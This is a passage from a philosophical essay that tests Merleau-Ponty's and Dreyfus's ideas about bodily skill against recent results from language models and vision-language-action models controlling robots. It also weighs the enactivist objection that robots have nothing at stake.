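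OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43, and OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. With partial credit, their scores were 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7. Astra succeeded in every attempt at the piano, abacus and cart tasks.

Every model reached the goal in every walking attempt. Since no model in Anthropic's study could get this humanoid to its feet, a ready-made walking controller probably kept it balanced. The models did much worse at tasks that used the hands. In 90 attempts, they put a combined total of only five dishes in the dishwasher rack and no laundry in the machine.

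It's easier to write a program in advance for playing the piano than for handling a shirt, even though the model has to read a melody and hit the right keys in order. A piano key stays where it is and moves in only one direction, while a shirt changes shape as soon as a hand touches it, and the sleeve that was on top may now hang over the edge of the drum.

Experiments with real robots show a similar division. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, used a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and did it very well by the fifth attempt. According to *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report on this and other experiments, Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 out of 20 trials, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its hole in only two out of 20. The puzzle is harder because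 a piece that is a few millimetres out catches on the edge of the hole, while a block can land anywhere in the bowl.

Astra has also controlled a real G1 by choosing from a library of ready-made movements. 智东西's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026) describes how researchers at Caltech and Stanford had it tidy a kitchen this way. It used pictures it had stored to find a drawer out of sight and fetch medicine from it. The work was so slow that the researchers sped up the video considerably.

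### Schneider's pattern in reverse

Language models are nearly the opposite of Schneider, who kept his habits but struggled to move on request. They can plan almost anything on request but have no habits to carry out the plan. A robot tester interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* says of making tea, "Ordering the steps is the easy part."

The kitchen experiments support Merleau-Ponty's conclusion that the thought of a goal and a working limb are not enough for skilled movement. In one way they are better evidence than Schneider's case, because they don't depend on Gelb and Goldstein's reports. When Berman and colleagues tell a language model to put a plate on the stove, it can state the goal correctly but nearly always fails to achieve it. The arm itself works, since MolmoAct uses it successfully with similar pictures and the same kind of command.

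An intellectualist could answer that the thought "Put the plate on the stove" is too vague, because it does not specify that the gripper has to move four centimetres to the left. The researchers found some support for this reply when they gave the models a cursor. A model could move the cursor over the picture from the gripper's camera to find out what was at that point and how far away it was. With the cursor, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6 to 32 per cent. So the model had failed in good part because it did not know exactly where things were, which is a failure of knowledge about the scene as much as of movement.

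The models differ from Schneider in what makes a movement hard. His difficulty depended on whether the movement had a point in his situation, whereas the models have trouble with precision, contact and soft materials whatever the purpose. A puzzle piece would be no easier to fit if the model were mending a child's toy. The models also never had the ability that Schneider lost after 24 years of using his body.

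Ian Waterman, who cannot feel his limbs and guides them by sight, is a closer match. In the block and puzzle tests, Astra likewise watches the gripper and decides where it should go, while a separate program calculates the joint angles. The models also do worse when they cannot see well, as Waterman does in the dark. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that all four language models scored lower on RoboColiseum, a set of simulated robot tasks, when testers added noise to the pictures or partly covered the lens.

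Waterman has had decades to learn how his body behaves, but the models often seem to lack this knowledge of the robots they control. Claude Opus 4.6 was walking a real four-legged robot through Anthropic's office with a cross marking the centre of its view. It saw a small bin to the left of the cross and concluded that the way was clear. The robot walked into the bin, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. Unlike Merleau-Ponty's practised driver, Opus 4.6 had to work out whether the robot would fit, and it reasoned as if the robot were no wider than the cross.

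This was one incident, but larger tests had similar results. The newsletter article *Gemini Robotics Released One Policy From Feet to Fingertips* describes HumanCLAW, in which nine models made decisions for a simulated body and a separate system carried them out. The best model succeeded in 16.8 per cent of 1,218 episodes, and the models lost track of the bodies they controlled. Berman and colleagues found that the four-legged robot navigated better with every model they tried when they gave the model a compass reading of the robot's direction. People get this kind of information from the body schema without having to ask for it.

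### Missing skill or a bad interface

These failures may occur because the models lack bodily skill, or because anyone would fail with an interface limited to still pictures, slow responses and awkward commands. A person would also look clumsy if she had to tie her shoelaces by typing coordinates every five seconds.

Slowness is one problem, but the paused simulations show that it is not the only one. When Astra tried to control a walking four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands a second, it could not produce them fast enough and lasted only five seconds.

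Performance also depends on feedback. On RoboColiseum, when the testers stopped reporting how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 per cent, and the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6. Astra completed four block-placing tasks when it had a record of its earlier moves, but only two of the four without it. In the two failures it picked up the block, then kept trying the same unsuccessful movement.

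The format of the commands has a less predictable effect. In Anthropic's study, the models did better when the commands left more of the movement to a trained controller. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports nearly the reverse for a real two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90 per cent of trials on a harder test when it guided the movements by sight, but in only 25 per cent on a simpler test when it had to choose preset movements from text descriptions. Ready-made movements presumably help only if they suit the task and the model can see their effects.

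The interface therefore explains much of the models' difficulty. The cursor experiment shows this most clearly, because performance improved without any change to the model. The best evidence that the models also lack skill is MolmoAct, which controls the same arm through much the same interface and succeeds where they usually fail. The difference is that MolmoAct was trained on records of robot movements.

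What the models learn from practice does not transfer well either. In one of Anthropic's navigation tasks, a model had to plan a whole route from a map and could not look while the robot walked. A few practice runs helped on a simple L-shaped corridor. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once, even after 20 practice runs. The researchers concluded that the models were learning a particular sequence of commands. Merleau-Ponty's organist could not play an unfamiliar organ by repeating a sequence of movements learned on another one.

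Another failure on RoboColiseum fits neither explanation. A model recognised a cooking pot but took hold of it awkwardly and could not lift it properly. When the testers added a hint to hold the handles, the model lifted the pot steadily with both hands. So the interface was good enough, and the model could make the movement. Any language model can state that pots have handles, so it cannot have lacked that fact either. But the handles did not prompt it to grasp them until the hint mentioned them. Merleau-Ponty would say that the pot did not solicit the right grip, much as a hammer often fails to prompt DF to take it by the handle.

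A fairer test of the two explanations would have people control the robot through the same interface. They would see only the model's still pictures, type numbers for each movement of the gripper, as the model does, and take as long as they liked. If they failed about as often as the models, the interface would explain the failures, but if they succeeded after a few minutes, they would have some ability that the models lack. Butter-Bench's human baseline was a step toward such a test, but its robot needed no dexterity.

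Even if people succeeded where the language model failed, what the model lacks might not have to come from having a body. Researchers could test this by keeping the same interface and training the model on its own attempts, so that practice changes the network and not just its notes. If the model then did as well as the people, it would have needed practice with this arm, but not a human body. Dreyfus's stronger claim would gain support only if the model kept failing after long practice, and failed in ways that a person with hands would not.

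### From September to November 2026

The models are improving so fast that any list of what they can't do may soon be out of date. XDOF, a robotics company, tests models by having them control real two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 trials of each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 per cent of trials and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2 per cent. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. No model had done either before, and earlier models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 valid trials.

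Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many tests into one index. It compares the best system at each date with π0, a robot model that led the index in October 2024. For two years, the odds that the best system would outscore π0 doubled about every five months. Since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks, and two language models now lead the index, ahead of every model built specifically for robots. Tasks that require precision showed no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, but the best system's odds on these tasks rose 21-fold in the next three months.

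A language model can outscore an older model and still fail at the job. On the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best language model completes one in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs $115. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for manipulation on Robots' Last Exam, which includes making milk tea, making coffee and working as a cashier, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

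Language models control robots by writing code, so for most of them skill with robots has tracked skill at coding. GPT-6.2 Astra, however, scores 382 points higher on the index than its coding results predict, which is about nine times the expected odds (10^(382/400)). Playground, which sells evaluations of robot models, believes that the companies have begun to train their models specifically for robots, though it concedes that public results cannot establish this. Such training would make these results harder to use against Dreyfus.

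If that is right, the newest models have already learned something about the bodies they control. GPT-6 Astra's putting the block in the bowl would then be better evidence against Dreyfus than GPT-6.2 Astra's handling of the T-shirt, because the earlier model's results match what its coding skill predicts. The T-shirt result may show only what a model can do once it has learned from robots.

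## Robots trained on movement data

MolmoAct had learned from records of robots moving, so it could work the kitchen arm that language models handled badly. Physical Intelligence, an American company that makes vision-language-action models, has explained in some detail how it trains them. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that folds laundry, assembles cardboard boxes and makes espresso.

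### How the espresso robot learned

The training starts from a language model that also accepts images, in this case the four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Gemma has not been trained to move anything, but it has learned from text and pictures what a cup looks like and that coffee goes in one.

The company then adds tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. Twenty thousand hours is about ten years of full-time work. In a typical demonstration, a person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. The training also includes more text and images from the web.

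The robot in the experiments had two arms with six joints each, a two-jawed gripper on each arm, and three cameras. The model receives the pictures, the positions of the joints and grippers, and an instruction such as "make me an espresso". It first produces a few words that name the next step, for example "pick up the coffee cup". A separate part of the network then produces an action chunk, which is a short sequence of joint angles and gripper commands, at 50 a second. A chunk of 50 commands would last one second, and the model must have another ready by then.

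Predicting a movement is harder than it sounds, because there is often more than one good way to move. If half the operators reached round a cup from the left and half from the right, a network that learned the average would drive the gripper straight into the cup. To avoid this, the researchers take a recorded movement *a*, mix it with random numbers *ω*, and train the network on the mixture

*x* = *ηa* + (1 − *η*)*ω*,

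where *η* is between 0 and 1. From *x* and the pictures, the network learns to predict *ω* − *a*, the difference between the noise and the real movement. When the robot is working, the network starts with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted difference at a time until it has a usable movement. Different noise leads to different movements, so the gripper can go left on one occasion and right on another.

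Copying people has limits. A robot that only imitates can at best do as well as the people who steered it. A small error can also put it in a position that no demonstration covered, where it is likely to make a larger one. The company therefore has the robot practise:

1. The robot attempts the task many times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an operator watches and takes over when things go wrong.
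2. A second, smaller network learns to estimate how many steps the robot still needs. Its estimate, *V*, is minus that number, and a failure counts as a very large number of steps.
3. For each moment in the recordings, the researchers calculate whether the next *N* steps went better than expected: *A* = *V*later − *V*now − *N*.
4. They label the movement "positive" if *A* is above a threshold and "negative" if it is not, then retrain the model with the labels attached. When the robot is working, they give the model the label "positive".

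Suppose the robot is holding a cup and has an estimated 100 steps to go. If it has 30 steps to go after the next 50, then *A* = −30 + 100 − 50 = 20, so it has saved 20 steps. If it drops the cup and now has 120 to go, *A* = −120 + 100 − 50 = −70. The labels let the model learn from bad attempts as well as good ones. Human corrections always count as positive.

Practice more than doubled the robot's hourly output at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and cut its failure rate on these tasks by about half. An espresso counted only if the robot ground the beans, pressed them down, locked the holder into the machine and served the coffee within 200 seconds, without spilling. In longer trials, the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours.

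### Whole bodies and car parts

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, divides the work between two models. One monitors the room and the robot's progress, and breaks the job into steps. The other, a vision-language-action model, turns each step into movement. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that earlier versions controlled only a humanoid's upper body, while this one also controls the legs. When someone asks the humanoid Apollo 2 to put a watering can in the green bin on the bottom shelf, it walks to the table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts the can in the bin.

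The robot is less reliable with its hands. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, the system unscrewed a light bulb 92 per cent of the time, but tied a rubbish bag only 44 per cent of the time and sealed a ziplock bag 40 per cent. The robots are also slow, and pause over movements that people make without stopping to think.

Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese report, gives DeepMind's success rates for several of the about 200 tasks it tested, alongside an earlier model's.

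| Task | Earlier model (%) | Gemini Robotics 2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5 | 100 |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0 | 93 |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on a table | 29 | 75 |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0 | 70 |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0 | 62 |
| Brush rubbish into a dustpan | 0 | 52 |
| Fold trousers | 0 | 40 |

This is fast progress for less than four months, if the earlier model is Gemini Robotics 2. The newer model still has trouble with cloth, as did the language models that tried to load a washing machine.

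DeepMind also tried the model at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. On working production lines, Apollo 2 took metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line would need them. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) calls this a proof of concept and notes that DeepMind has not disclosed the number of trials, the time the task took or the speed of the line.

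The task was also narrow. Brackets are rigid, a separate model kept track of the order, and engineers had spent several weeks training the system further. If 96 per cent is the success rate for a single bracket, the robot would fill a container of ten without a mistake only about two times in three (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). Still, the head of Apptronik, which makes Apollo 2, said performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line.

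### Transfer, recovery and practice

Merleau-Ponty expected a habit not only to succeed often but also to carry over to new instruments and limbs, adapt when something goes wrong, and become finer with practice.

Skills learned on one robot now transfer surprisingly well to others. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that tasks it had demonstrated only on ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot, also worked on the Apollo humanoid and on a pair of Franka arms, and vice versa. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, Gemini Robotics 2 uses the same trained network with two makes of robot hand and with a gripper.

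A robot that the model has never controlled is a harder case. Parada writes that a smaller version of the model can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot's shape, sensors and joints are very different. At a minute each, 200 examples would take a little over three hours. That is not so different from the hour or so that Merleau-Ponty's organist needed on an unfamiliar organ. But he explored the instrument by himself, while the robot needs someone to supply the examples. He could also play his whole programme afterwards, whereas Parada does not say how many of the model's old tasks it can do on a new robot.

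The pastry tongs are closer to the blind man's cane, since the robot must control their tips through the hand that holds them. It did this perfectly, but it may have practised with the same tongs. To match Merleau-Ponty's description, a robot that had learned with short tongs would have to be able to use long ones after trying them on one or two pastries.

The robot can recover from mistakes at two speeds. The planning model can detect that a step has failed and try again, but this is slow, like a person stopping to think. The movement model recovers faster because it uses new pictures for each chunk of movement. If a shirt slips, the next chunk can start from where the shirt is now. Operators who took over during practice also gave π∗0.6 examples of how to correct mistakes. It made espresso for thirteen hours, which suggests that it can handle small mishaps. A stricter test would be to pull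 a shirt away at random moments during folding and count how often the robot recovers.

DeepMind also gave Gemini Robotics 2.5 a mechanism that adjusts its movements during a task to avoid hazards. With this mechanism, it completed tasks safely 33 per cent more often near obstacles and 43 per cent more often near people.

π∗0.6 meets the requirement of refinement most clearly. Practice changes its network, whereas GPT-6 Astra had only its notes and the record of the game. However, π∗0.6 does not improve while it works. The robot collects attempts with its network fixed, and the engineers then retrain it, starting each time from the general model and not from the latest version. Kanishka Rao, a director of robotics at DeepMind, told reporters that people adjust after one or two mistakes and that robots learn far less efficiently.

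Other AI systems can now help train these robots. DeepMind's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon builds simulated copies of real scenes and varies them to provide thousands of practice runs. It also analyzes videos of failed attempts, suggests what went wrong, and tests possible fixes.

### Whether the body has to resemble ours

Dreyfus thought a network would need a body structured like ours to learn our skills. The espresso robot has no legs, fingers or sense of touch, but it does have a sense of where its joints are, which Ian Waterman lacks. It learned to fold shirts and make coffee, so at least these skills do not require a human-like body.

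Dreyfus could point out that people steered the arms. An operator with a lifetime of experience handling laundry decided where to grip the shirt and which wrinkles to smooth out. The robot got a sense of which differences matter from her, whereas Dreyfus thought a learner had to get it from its own body. It got this sense more directly than a language model can, since her movements show things she might be unable to put into words. But as with language models, this defence gives up his claim about the individual learner. Through trial and error, the robot then went beyond what its operators had shown it.

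Robots can also learn from people who are not controlling a robot. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, 2025) describes a model trained on recordings of people doing household tasks. The researchers tracked the people's hand positions and treated each person as another kind of robot. In one task, the robot data showed eggs being put into cartons, but only the human recordings showed them being sorted by colour, and the robot learned to sort them. When the model had already trained on a wide enough variety of robots, places and tasks, the human recordings nearly doubled its performance in situations that only those recordings covered. The researchers suggest that varied training leads the network to represent human and robot movements in similar ways.

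A network that can use a recording of a hand to guide a gripper seems to have learned a way of dealing with a type of situation, not just a set of movements. Merleau-Ponty would have recognised this from cases like the cook who shuts a drawer with her hip. The result therefore supports his description of habit, but counts against Dreyfus's claim that a human body structure is required.

The egg experiment is weaker evidence than it appears, though, because the robot could already pick up an egg. It learned from people what to do with the eggs, not how firmly to hold them. A two-jawed gripper also works much like a finger and thumb, and all these robots reach with jointed arms. A robot built like an elephant's trunk would better test how much the body's shape matters.

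### Nothing to lose

If the people marking π∗0.6's attempts had counted every spilled coffee as a success, the robot would have learned to spill coffee quickly and reliably. Enactivists, who hold that mind grows out of the activity of living things, would say this robot has no standard of its own. A person has to supply one, just as a person had to give V-JEPA 2 a picture of its goal.

Ezequiel Di Paolo traces such standards back to the living cell in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005). A cell constantly produces the molecules and membrane it consists of, and it dies if it stops. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this self-production autopoiesis. Di Paolo argues that autopoiesis is not enough, since it allows only for being alive or dead. For things to go better or worse for an organism, it must also be able to register that it is approaching the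 limit of what it can survive and act in time, an ability he calls adaptivity. A bacterium that swims toward sugar has both autopoiesis and adaptivity. Sugar is food because of what the bacterium needs, not because of sugar's chemistry alone.

Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke applied the idea to robots in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009). They accept that robots such as Brooks's have bodies and respond to what they sense, but deny that this makes anything matter to the robot. They argue that things can matter only to a system that produces and maintains its own identity and regulates its interactions with the world so as to stay viable. Apollo 2 does neither, since people make its parts and replace them when they break, and it would be in the same condition if it put every bracket in the wrong place.

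As an argument about practical knowledge, the objection runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent has a skill only if it acts well by a standard that is its own.
2. A standard is the agent's own only if the agent has something at stake in meeting it.
3. Only a system that has to keep itself going has anything at stake.
4. Present-day robots do not have to keep themselves going, so they have no skills.

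This is a constitutive claim, so a higher success rate at Mercedes-Benz would not refute it. Someone who rejects it has to show that one of the steps in the argument is wrong.

### Objectives, artificial needs and indifference

A training objective might give a robot something at stake even though it isn't alive, contrary to the third step. The second network in π∗0.6's training does something like what Di Paolo asks for, because its estimate falls when the gripper drops a cup and rises when the robot recovers. An enactivist will object that engineers chose the objective, but an outside origin can't disqualify a standard by itself. Our own standards also have an outside origin, since hunger hurts because of how we evolved and not because we decided it should.

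Hunger, however, matters to the baby because starving would kill it, while a low estimate affects the robot only by changing the next round of training. After training, π∗0.6 works without the second network, so it no longer has even that running estimate of how badly things are going. The objective explains how the robot learned to make coffee well, but it is probably not something the robot has at stake.

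Another possibility is to build robots that have needs. Di Paolo tried a simple version in *Homeostatic Adaptation to Inversion of the Visual Field and Other Sensorimotor Disruptions* (2000). He simulated wheeled robots, each controlled by a small neural network whose connections changed only when the activity of its neurons left a set range. Over many generations, he selected robots that approached lights and kept their neural activity within that range. Then he swapped their left and right light sensors, much as Kohler's goggles inverted people's vision. The robots drove away from the light at first, but after a long time some began to approach it again, although he had never selected them for coping with swapped sensors.

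Internal instability made these robots relearn, which is a real advance on robots that need a person to tell them when they have failed. But Di Paolo had chosen the range of neural activity that counted as stable, and his selection process had linked that range to the lights. The robot would also stay intact if its neurons remained outside the range forever.

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio go further in *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019). They propose making robots from soft, damageable materials with sensors throughout, so that the robots have to look after themselves. Such robots would at least be vulnerable. But a Roomba already returns to its dock when its battery is low, and few people think it minds running out. If the third step requires a system to make its own parts, as a cell does, neither a battery nor a soft skin is enough. If vulnerability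 is enough, engineers could probably build a robot that qualifies, and the objection would apply only to today's robots.

The first two steps seem to me the weakest part of the argument, if skill is the ability to do something well and adjust to circumstances. A factory worker who hates her job and doesn't care whether the car gets finished can still put every bracket in the right place. She surely cares about her wages and about keeping her fingers, as enactivists can point out, but these concerns don't determine which bracket goes where. The production line sets that standard for her, just as it does for Apollo 2.

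Metabolism has just as little to do with how to fold a shirt. Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Xabier Barandiaran try to address this problem in *Sensorimotor Life* (2017), where they suggest that habits, like cells, sustain themselves. A habit lasts because people exercise it and fades if they neglect it, so it can go well or badly in its own right. This account is much closer to Merleau-Ponty's, and a machine could satisfy it more easily because it would not have to be alive. π∗0.6 does not satisfy it yet, because its network does not change between rounds of training, however many espressos it makes.

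Caring may still affect how well someone does a job, especially when something happens outside its routine. The bored worker will stop if she sees smoke or notices that a colleague's sleeve has caught in the conveyor. A robot that went on sorting brackets would be failing to adjust to circumstances, and so would lack some practical knowledge, whatever it feels. But a robot might avoid this failure without caring. Gemini Robotics 2's planning model can already stop the robot when someone comes too close, and it can draw on what people have written about smoke and caught sleeves. Researchers could test this by staging a few such emergencies, without mentioning them in the instructions, and comparing the robots with workers on the same line. If the robots responded to as many emergencies as the workers did, it would be hard to say what their skill lacked because they had nothing to lose.
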